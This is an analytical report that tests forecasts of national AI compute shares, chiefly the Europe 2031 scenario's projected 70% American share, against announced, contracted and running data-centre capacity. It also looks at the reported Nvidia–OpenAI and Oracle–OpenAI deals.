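# Testing forecasts of AI dominance against announced and realised investment

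## What can be counted between an announcement and a running data centre

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. These chips sit in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Scenarios about the geopolitics of AI often project how much of this capacity each country will hold, and cite big investment deals as signs that one country is pulling ahead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for instance, puts Europe's current share at 5% of the world total, and has Europe aim for 15% by 2031 in an alternative ending where it changes course. Critics respond by citing deals that fell through. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped a planned expansion of its data centre in Abilene, Texas. According to *OpenAI Stargate*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI chips and data centres, OpenAI directed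 that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900-megawatt (MW) site. A cancellation can therefore mean that fewer chips are installed, that the same chips go elsewhere, or that another company uses the site. Which of these matters depends on what the scenario meant by dominance and how far the project had got.

### Four meanings of dominance

The simplest claim is that most of the world's AI chips are in one country. Customs records are good evidence for compute share by location, because most countries import their chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from such records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

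Older figures that give the United States 75% of AI computing performance and China 15% still circulate. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and describe shares of the total performance in a dataset of 500 machines, which is only a sample of the world's. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who worked with Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses the same two numbers to support the statement that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute". That statement treats the sample as the world total and the machines' location as evidence of who controls them.

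The evidence on who owns computing capacity comes from chip makers' sales and the purchases that large buyers disclose. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of it is abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and looked for the operator of each. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These numbers are rough, because the paper could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Still, they make it hard to count a new campus in Europe,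 for example, as simply a loss of American control. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data held abroad, though the paper adds that a legal claim becomes actual control only if the company cooperates or the government can enforce it.

A third claim is that one country's models are better. The usual measure is the capability gap, which is the number of months by which one group's best models trail another's on the same tests. Chip counts are weak evidence of this gap. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but equal to it in AI models. If that rating is even roughly right, a scenario can be correct about compute and wrong about the lead in models that was supposed to follow from it.

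The power to deny others access to chips can also be tracked through export rules, licences, shipments and estimates of smuggling. The rules can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule the following January allowed case-by-case licences. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that these could cover up to one million chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had evaded the controls to bring chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

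An absence of American chips in China is ambiguous evidence because Beijing restricts them too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

### The stages of a project

The first public record of a data centre project is a press release giving its announced capacity, which is the capacity that someone has said they will build. The figure is often a maximum ("up to") or a total over several years. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* mentions a report that the campus Huawei is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia could grow to as many as 50 buildings under an unconfirmed second phase. By Epoch AI's count, three AI buildings were running there in November 2026.

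The next step may be a letter of intent, a signed statement of plans that normally obliges neither side to carry them out. Readers can usually recognise it by the words "intend" or "plan to" in the press release or in a filing to the stock market regulator. Headline writers still call it a deal, so an optimist may count the sum as investment. If the letter lapses, a critic may count the same sum as lost investment, though nobody had promised to spend it.

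A binding contract appears in company accounts. The seller reports signed business it has not yet delivered as remaining performance obligations, and the buyer reports purchase commitments. These totals can cover several years. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports, for example, that the cloud company CoreWeave will receive $11.9 billion for server infrastructure "over the next few years". That figure is comparable with one year's capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) only after it is spread over the years of the contract. Adding the two would count the same spending twice, because the customer's rent pays for chips that the cloud company has already booked as capital expenditure.

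Permits and power supply come next. The records for these are local, and include air quality permits for generators, building permits and statements by the electricity utility. It is easy to confuse requested power with supplied power in these records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* quotes the Memphis utility on xAI's Colossus data centre in May 2025, when xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. A figure of 300 MW would include the requested power and be twice what the site was getting from the grid.

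A series of dated satellite images is the best record of construction. Analysts can follow the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof, and then the cooling equipment and substations, but the images show only the outside of the buildings. Analysts can also read too much into a pause. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign of delay, which does not mean the project was abandoned.

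It is harder to tell whether the building has power and is running. The clues are small: blurred colours over turning cooling fans, water vapour above cooling towers, and parked cars where there used to be trucks. At Horinger, Epoch AI did not count one building in March 2026 because it could see no vapour and a crane still stood over the roof. It counted the building as operational in May. Official paperwork can also be filed before a building is running. The local government announced a completion filing for another Horinger building in September 2026, and Epoch AI allows three more months for workers to fit the servers.

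Chip makers' revenue is the broadest record of installed chips, but it includes sales of chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that servers can take weeks or months to start running after they reach the data centre. A projection of compute share ought to be about realised compute, meaning chips that someone has installed, powered and made available.

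Even when a data centre is running, it may be unclear who uses its chips and how heavily. Companies often keep the rental arrangements for a given site secret. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* puts the average power draw of large sites at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Google and Meta also use a good part of their chips to rank advertisements and search results, so a company's total stock of chips overstates what it uses for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

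The completion rate is the share of announced capacity that is running by its stated date. Calculating it requires figures for announced and running capacity at the same site and in the same unit, but the figures often cover different sites or use different units.

### The same gigawatts in several deals

Many companies can be involved in one data centre, and Epoch AI's database has separate fields for the chip owner, user, investors, builders and energy companies. For Abilene, it lists Oracle as the chip owner, OpenAI as the user, and SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle as investors. Each of these companies can truthfully announce the project as its own, and so can the chip supplier and the site's developer. A reader who adds up the announcements will count the same building four or five times.

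Brand names make counting harder. OpenAI and Oracle plan 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres that OpenAI calls Stargate sites, although heise online notes that they apparently fall outside the joint venture of that name and do not involve SoftBank. Whether they belong in a Stargate total depends on whether "Stargate" means the company or the label. This confuses reporters. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (23 September 2025) describes the Abilene site as "operational" and able to deliver 5.5 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first working building to about three days later, with 103 MW for its computing equipment, and puts all eight buildings at 824 MW.

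Cancellations can be miscounted in the same way. If three partners each announced the same 1 GW project and it is cancelled, the loss is 1 GW. Listing the sites and counting each building once, before matching buildings to announcements, avoids this error.

### Megawatts, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies mostly quote capacity in units of power, but they don't always say whether they mean facility power or IT power. Facility power is the electricity that the data centre can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, after cooling, lighting and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

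Neither figure measures computing, which Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, based on the number of 8-bit operations per second on the maker's data sheet. A site with 1 GW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 714 MW of IT power (1 GW divided by 1.4). Dividing this by the IT power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed in H100e gives the site's total computing capacity. The chip figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

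| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 714 MW | H100e in 714 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 492,000 | 492,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 342,000 | 865,000 |

With a peak PUE of 1.2, the GB200 site would hold about 1.01 million H100e. If the announced gigawatt referred to IT power, the site would hold 1.21 million. The ambiguity of "one gigawatt" therefore leaves an uncertainty of 40%, even if all other facts are agreed. The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's disclosure of an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this figure means IT power, and so estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

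The table also explains how a country's share can rise in one unit and fall in the other. If two countries each have 500,000 H100e, one in H100s and the other in newer GB200s, the first needs 727 MW of IT power and the second 413 MW. The country with H100s then has 64% of the power but half of the computing capacity. If each country instead had 500 MW of IT power, the country with H100s would have only 36% of the H100e. Less efficient chips make a country's share larger in gigawatts than in H100e, which is one reason estimates of China's share disagree.

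Real sites show a wider spread in computing capacity per megawatt. Huawei's Horinger campus has 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100e, compared with 636 MW and 769,000 H100e at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Horinger has 27% of the Atlanta site's power but about 11% of its computing capacity. The chips may not explain all of that gap, since Epoch AI also scales down its chip counts at Horinger for a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

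H100-equivalents (H100e) are an imperfect measure because, as Epoch AI notes, chips also differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability. The conversion is most accurate for training models and less informative about how well a chip serves users afterwards. But the unit can still help identify implausible figures. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100e, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts total worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million by late 2025. The ranking also lists 19,800 MW for the American clusters, which implies about 2,000 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for GB200s. The most likely explanation is that the total includes planned clusters, since the Epoch AI dataset behind the ranking contains both planned and existing ones.

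Announced sums of money also need to be converted into gigawatts. Epoch AI's current rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Most of the figures above for individual sites are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI finds data centres through news, company statements, other databases and satellite images. It confirms each one by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation, a combination that warehouses lack. It then looks for permits and company documents, and follows the construction through dated images.

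The central step rests on heat. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and equipment outside the building usually has to remove it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns these into a cooling capacity per unit. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

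The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives facility power. To convert power to H100e, Epoch AI uses the chip type if a company has disclosed it. Otherwise it infers the type from what the owner was buying about one quarter earlier.

One can follow the method by hand for a Google building in Omaha. The image shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit states the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by standard industry conversions comes to 212 MW. Few cases are this straightforward. The product specifications would allow errors of a factor of two either way. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same reference values, so the agreement somewhat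 overstates its accuracy. An estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so if the estimate is 500 MW, the true value could easily be 360 or 700 MW. Mistaking the kind of equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once got 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Wisconsin site because it took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It tries to guard against this by comparing sources. For Abilene it had six, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building.

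On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database misses obscure sites and many sites under 100 MW, and these smaller sites could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Most of the sites in the database are American, and Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold abroad to balance this, so adding up the database by country would give a poor estimate of each country's share of compute.

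Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so it leaves out projects that were announced but never begun. A completion rate computed from this database alone would therefore be too high. A test of whether pledges are kept has to start from a list of announcements instead.

### What satellite images can verify

The Federation of American Scientists' study checked announcements against images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building a 100 MW data centre. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A free, low-resolution image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel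 was only nearing completion around August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but images from late May and June still show foundation work, which makes that explanation difficult to accept.

Khazna also moved the opening date. It first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then in April 2025 gave December 2026 for an initial phase. The completion rate measured at the first date was zero. Calling the project a failure at that point would also have been wrong, because the building was under construction and the revised date was 26 months after groundbreaking, which is normal in an industry where most projects take 18 to 30.

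The study found that overhead images could show when a company was exceeding its permits, as at Colossus in Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counts of turbines or cooling towers are about the most precise evidence such images provide. The study's range for Colossus's power, from Epoch AI's calculations, is 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

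Ordinary satellite images can't show chips, server racks or indoor chillers, and they reveal little about activity after construction ends. Clouds can block the view, and recent sharp images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. According to the study, analysts probably can't find data centres from images alone either, because many look like any other large industrial building. They first need an address from a permit, press release or local newspaper, and these sources are scarcest in the countries whose compute is most in dispute.

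## Europe 2031 and its projection of a 70% American share of AI compute

Europe 2031 is a scenario in which Europe has too little AI compute to bargain with and ends up at the mercy of the United States and China. A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published it in June 2026. Its seven original authors include Daan Juijn of the Brussels think tank Arq Foundation, Judith Dada of the venture capital fund Visionaries Club, and Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind. The writer Tom Chivers turned their draft into a narrative. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the group worked mostly in its free time and took no money from the AI industry. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that the scenario was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles.

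*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows two fictional characters, a French official at the European Commission and a German founder who has moved to San Francisco, from January 2025 to March 2031. It presents the events up to June 2026 as real. After that, Europe responds to its dependence on American AI with rules that push public bodies to buy European software, although European models are well behind. In 2027 hackers use a freely downloadable Chinese model to break into the organisations that switched. By 2029 computing capacity is so scarce that the US government rations American companies' AI services by country, and Europe's allocation falls by about half. European firms fail or sell themselves to American buyers, and public debt rises. In 2031 the US government demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing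 machines. Europe can accept, turn to China, or refuse both and risk losing both American AI and Chinese industrial supplies.

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) first recommends that Europe bring tens of gigawatts of compute onto its soil through special economic zones, faster permits and partnerships with American providers. The sites would have to stay under European jurisdiction, and Europe would get guaranteed access to frontier models in return. The summary also recommends a small coalition with countries such as Japan and South Korea, labour laws closer to Denmark's, more investment in robotics and industrial AI, and a hopeful account of what AI could do for society.

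Europe 2031 says that its storyline is "not meant to be a prediction" and that the exact dates are not the point, but it considers this kind of future plausible enough to take very seriously. The compute figures come from a separate estimate with its own sources and arithmetic, so readers can check them without judging the storyline.

### From 30 to 373 gigawatts

Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, according to Epoch AI, to 373 GW in 2031. The 2031 figure is adapted from an older forecast of 435 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. Europe 2031 lowers that forecast because growth has already slowed from 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold, and it projects a further slowdown to 1.25-fold by 2031.

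The forecast's "2031" must mean the end of that year. It gives Europe almost 21 GW, while the boxes beside the story's chapters, which list American and European totals for each date, still have Europe at 17.8 GW in March 2031. The world total would therefore grow by an average of 52% a year for six years.

Europe 2031 then checks whether the industry could make enough chips for 373 GW. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, the paper projects that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could supply 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. The paper halves this because the machines also make other chips and because memory and packaging are in short supply. That leaves 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the 373 GW needed.

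The forecast passes this check by a wider margin than Europe 2031 suggests. EUV machines only have to supply what the world adds after the start of 2026, about 343 GW, plus replacements for retired chips. Chips that China makes without these machines don't count against the limit either. However, the halving is a round number with no source. A production ceiling is also poor evidence of what companies will buy, power and house. This one rules out a total of 900 GW, but it would allow 200 GW as well as 373 GW.

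### The American share as a remainder

Europe 2031 estimates European capacity from its own database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. The sites total about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031, of which 37% is in France. This assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced. The authors acknowledge that some projects will fail and that others are not yet public, and they expect these errors to partly balance out. Such a list can also count a project twice. AI World gives the example of the planned Volt AI Gigafactory in the Netherlands, which might later become one of the EU's own "gigafactories", the large AI data centres that the EU wants to support.

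The 21 GW figure looks ambitious compared with an industry forecast. MUFG's *AI Weekly 7 31 Europe Data Center Market* (2026) reproduces the European Data Centre Association's figures for colocation centres, which rent space to other companies. Their IT power grows from 10.4 GW in 2026 to 23.6 GW in 2031. That is 13 GW of growth for all computing, whereas Europe 2031 projects 19 GW for AI alone. Both can be right only if companies put much of the AI capacity in their own data centres, which the association's figures exclude.

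In the story's boxes, Europe gains 6.2 GW between January 2028 and January 2029, but only 1.6 GW in the following thirteen months. Its share of the world total peaks at 8% in 2028 and then falls to between 5% and 6%. Some of this decline is probably a by-product of using a list of sites drawn up in 2026. Given the usual construction times, such a list will include the most openings for 2027 and 2028 and will miss many sites that open in 2030 or 2031.

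Europe 2031 assigns 11% of the total, or 41 GW, to the rest of the world outside China and the United States. It supports this figure with gigawatt-scale announcements in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which total 23.6 GW. The other 17 GW would have to come from smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan, or from unannounced projects. The sources it links to show that at least two of the entries, of 1 GW each, rest on memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding.

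China has about 11% of the world's AI compute today, measured in gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips. Europe 2031 raises this to 15% by 2031, in line with work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published. It notes that China's current share is only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips are less efficient. It uses gigawatts because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, and both use the same hardware. In H100e, the American share would be about 75% instead of 70% if the efficiency gap stayed as it is.

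| Region | Share in 2031 | GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5.6% | 21 | Database of existing and announced sites |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 | Announcements of 23.6 GW, plus judgement |
| China | 15% | 56 | Unpublished work by the AI Futures Project |
| United States | 68.4% | 255 | What remains of 373 GW |

Europe 2031 puts the American share of AI compute at "a bit less than 70%" without counting any American data centres. On its own figures, American capacity would have to grow nearly tenfold in five and a half years, from 26.3 GW in June 2026 to about 255 GW. The natural way to test that growth would be against a list of American sites, permits and power contracts, which the forecast does not include.

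Europe 2031 calculates the American share by subtracting other regions' compute from the world total, so failed projects elsewhere make it larger. It holds the world total fixed, on the grounds that chip makers already sell nearly everything they can produce. If a campus in France or Abu Dhabi never opens, the calculation assigns its chips to the United States, whether or not American grids could power them.

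A May 2026 draft of Europe 2031 cites the AI Futures Project's split of AI compute for the end of the decade, which gives 84% to the United States, nearly 16% to China and almost nothing to anyone else. The published version has a similar Chinese share but gives nearly 17% to Europe and the rest of the world, largely because of projects announced there. Announced projects outside the United States therefore help lower the projected American share to 70%.

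### Where the figures disagree

*Europe 2031* puts Europe's current share of AI compute at roughly 5% and its capacity at the end of 2026 at about 2 GW. If world capacity starts 2026 at 30 GW and grows 2.2-fold, it will reach 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's share will be 3%. For Europe to keep its 5%, world capacity could grow by only a third in 2026, to 40 GW.

There is a larger mismatch in the story's boxes, which give the United States 17.3 GW and Europe 1.4 GW throughout 2025. The American figure is only 58% of a 30 GW total, but the chapter on June 2026 has the United States hosting 80% of the world's AI compute.

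A mix of units could explain both problems. If the 30 GW is facility power and the boxes show IT power, dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a world total of 21.4 GW and an American share of 81%. The American figure in the boxes is growing fast enough to double over 2026. If the world total also doubles, Europe's 2 GW is just under 5% of it at the end of the year. This explanation is a guess, because the forecast's text does not specify which kind of power it means. If it is right, the 373 GW is also IT power, and the world's AI data centres would need about 450 to 520 GW of facility power in 2031.

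The starting figure of 80% for the American share is open to dispute, since Epoch AI estimates 72% from customs records. A share of just under 70% in 2031 would be a fall of just over 10 percentage points from the first figure, but only just over 2 from the second. The forecast doesn't show the United States increasing its share in either case. Its lead over Europe even narrows slightly, from 15 to 1 in June 2026 to 12.3 to 1 in March 2031. Europe 2031 attributes the disaster it describes to rationing and Europe's growing need for AI, while Europe's share of compute stays about the same.

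*Europe 2031* also uses "share" in different senses. In the June 2026 chapter, Europe and the United States "host" 5% and 80% respectively, while in the summary Europe "controls" its 5%. In the April 2029 chapter, American companies "operate" 70% of the world's compute. The European database counts sites by location, whereas the Chinese figure counts chips by owner. If the United States hosts 70% of AI compute, its companies probably operate more than that, because they have many data centres abroad.

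The alternative ending has a smaller discrepancy. If Europe reaches 15%, it gains a little over 9 percentage points over the default. Europe 2031 takes about 9 points from the United States, 1.5 from China and a little from everyone else, which adds up to more than Europe gains. Rounding may explain the difference.

### The deals that fell apart

On 20 June 2026 The Guardian criticised the scenario because several of the American deals named in Europe 2031 had fallen through. In their chapter on August 2025, Juijn and colleagues mention a $300 billion agreement between OpenAI and Oracle, most of it to be spent on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. In the chapter on February 2025, the German founder is impressed that bulldozers are already at work on a site in Texas.

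The criticism matters for the story's account of the recent past because Europe 2031 says that everything before its speculative part really happened, apart from the two characters' private lives. Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent, so saying the company committed to invest is too strong.

Europe 2031 also uses the deals to support its argument. People in San Francisco see them as proof that AI will transform the economy, while officials in Brussels compare them to the credit default swaps of 2007, the complex contracts that helped cause the financial crisis. The officials turn out to be wrong about AI. If the deals collapsed, however, they were at least partly right about the financing, and the story gives them little credit for that.

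Europe 2031 says on its About page that it expects to have got some facts wrong and asks for corrections. It adds that it does "not mean to hide from criticism behind a cover of fiction". Both deals are still in the French edition of 25 July, five weeks after The Guardian's article.

The projected 70% does not depend on either deal, because Europe 2031 derives the world total from past growth and chip production, and the other regions' shares from announced sites and outside estimates. If the deals' failure showed that money for data centres was running out, the forecast of 373 GW would be too high, but the American share would fall only if American projects suffered more than those elsewhere.

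The European and Asian projects offer a better basis for criticising the forecast itself. It assumes that most announced projects go ahead, although two already fail in the story's June 2026 chapter, where Fluidstack, a cloud provider, gives up a gigawatt-scale site near Paris and OpenAI drops a large data centre in Britain.

### The price of a 15% share

Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes on technology policy, calculated what the alternative in *Europe 2031* would require. Fifteen per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031 is about 55 GW, compared with about 2 GW in Europe today. Running continuously, 55 GW would use about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

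The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the sites always run at full capacity. At the average draw of 60–80% that Epoch AI reports, they would use 290 to 385 TWh. Europe 2031 also projects that Europe will have 21 GW without its proposal, so the proposal adds 34 GW rather than 53. Even so, this is an enormous amount of electricity for a continent with high energy prices and crowded grids, and the paper calls for investment on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime.

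Kaltheuner also expects American cloud companies to ask for a lot in return, such as tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, since they can put their chips in Virginia or the Gulf instead. The middle powers that are supposed to bargain alongside Europe would be competing with it for the same chips.

Kaltheuner's main objection is that the case for paying this price depends on several premises all being true. AI must spread through the whole economy within years. The best American models must keep a lasting lead, and that lead must be valuable to both the companies that own the models and the countries that rent them. Europe must also have a real chance in robotics, a field where Amazon already has more than a million machines. She finds that Europe 2031 vividly describes the consequences of ignoring a true warning but does not discuss those of acting on a false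 one.

The lasting lead is the premise with the most evidence against it. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI's finding that the gap between the leading models and those behind them shrank from as much as one to two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. Europe 2031 depends on AI speeding up its own development, so that the gap widens again. In its scenario, Washington and Beijing also ban new open-weight frontier models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Without that ban, European companies could probably fall back on a free model that was somewhat behind. Kaltheuner doubts that China would give up one of its best means of spreading its technology, and she notes that nobody can withdraw the models already released. But those models would be of little help if new ones improved as fast as they do in the scenario.

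A long chain of premises does make the whole scenario less likely. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only 33%. But they are not independent, because very rapid progress in AI would make several of them true together. Even a one-in-three risk of the scenario's outcome could justify a very expensive precaution. Settling the question would require comparing the cost of unneeded data centres with the cost of lost access, and neither Kaltheuner nor "Europe 2031" estimates both.

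### Would data centres in Europe secure access?

Europe 2031 treats a large European share of compute as a deterrent. In the epilogue, the French official argues that 15% or 20% would have been enough to serve most European customers, and that Washington would not have risked losing access to that capacity. Kaltheuner replies that the story itself gives reason to doubt this, because the United States rations its AI services in 2029 when it is short of compute. She sees no reason why a guarantee would hold once it became a burden.

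The details of the rationing rule support her. It covers inference, which means running trained models for users. Each American provider may sell at most 25% of its frontier inference to customers in a middle group of about a hundred countries, which includes most of Europe. European customers alone had been using almost a quarter, so sharing the quota with the rest of the group roughly halves their supply. The limit applies to the provider's sales, apparently wherever its machines are, so an American-run data centre near Paris would not avoid it unless European governments could compel the operator to keep serving Europe. Europe 2031's condition about European jurisdiction is meant to deal with this, but the paper does not explain how Europe would enforce it against a company whose models and engineers are in the United States.

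*Europe 2031* appeared the day before the Trump administration banned two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Punto Informatico's *AI nel 2031*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw them. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

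The real withdrawal is good evidence that the American government can cut off access to a frontier model using powers it already has. It is weaker evidence for the rationing in Europe 2031, which results from a shortage of compute, sorts countries into groups and is lasting, whereas the real withdrawal ended after 19 days.

The episode is not evidence about compute share, since the United States had the same share of the world's AI compute on 13 June as on 11 June. More chips in Europe would have given Europeans more capacity to run other models, but would not have brought Fable back, because the order was directed at Anthropic.

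### A story or an analysis

Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how foreign policy makers deal with inconclusive evidence, complains in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026) that the narrative hides its assumptions. In her view, *Europe 2031* assumes that data centres will protect Europe from pressure even though the leading AI companies stay in the United States. It also assumes either that building more data centres will not speed up AI development or that faster development is not a danger worth fighting. She also objects that it treats the conflict as one between countries, when it could equally be between a few very powerful companies and everyone else.

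Weiler suggests that other stories would be just as believable. In one, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres but gains little independence. In another, cheaper copies reproduce advances in the best models so quickly that losing access to the originals does only modest harm. A commenter on her post adds that the plot depends on AI being powerful enough to ruin economies that lack the best models, but not so powerful that it creates abundance and makes this kind of competition irrelevant.

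Another commenter defended Europe 2031 by arguing that a story, unlike an analysis, is meant to change minds and prompt action, and compared the two to a fire alarm and a fire-safety report. The commenter also asked whether there had been less debate about Europe's choices since the scenario came out, and argued that Europe needs some power of its own before it can do anything about the wider risks of AI.

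Weiler largely accepted the point about stories but thought they need accompanying analysis, because a badly considered response can be worse than none. She recognised that Europe 2031 provides some analysis in its summary, FAQ and compute forecast, but worried that most people would read only the story, which ends with a clear message about what Europe should have done. She admitted that she was not in Brussels and had a poor sense of how the debate there was going.

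The fire-alarm defence is also more generous than Europe 2031's own account of its aims, which says the story was meant to be internally consistent and technically sound. That invites readers to check it. Every chapter has a box giving American and European compute capacity to a tenth of a gigawatt, up to 219.9 GW for the United States in March 2031. The caveats about unbuilt sites and Chinese chips are in footnotes on a separate page.

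## Two OpenAI agreements: $100 billion from Nvidia and $300 billion with Oracle

*Europe 2031* cites Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI's agreement to pay the cloud company Oracle $300 billion for computing capacity. Adding them to get $400 billion of investment would combine OpenAI's funding with its spending. The Guardian objected that such deals had fallen through, which is true of Nvidia's original plan but not of the Oracle contract.

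### From a letter of intent to a share purchase

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of data centres with Nvidia's systems (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia said it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 and would use Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. If the stages were equal, OpenAI would have received about $10 billion per gigawatt.

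Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, according to Fortune (2025). In its next quarterly report, in November, Nvidia warned investors that it might never sign a definitive agreement with OpenAI. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed in early December that the companies still had not signed one. OpenAI's deal with the rival chip maker AMD was further along. The two companies' finance chiefs had signed it on 5 October, according to 林's *輝達財報提醒：對OpenAI千億美元投資案 並非板上釘釘*, a Taiwanese news report on Nvidia's accounts. The deal covers 6 GW of AMD chips and lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price rises.

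On 31 January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia would join OpenAI's new funding round. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026) quotes him as calling it potentially "the largest investment we've ever made". In early February he said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". That accurately describes a letter of intent, but investors had treated it as a commitment. On 19 February Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI*, reported that Nvidia was about to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in place of the earlier plan. The investment would no longer depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI deployed.

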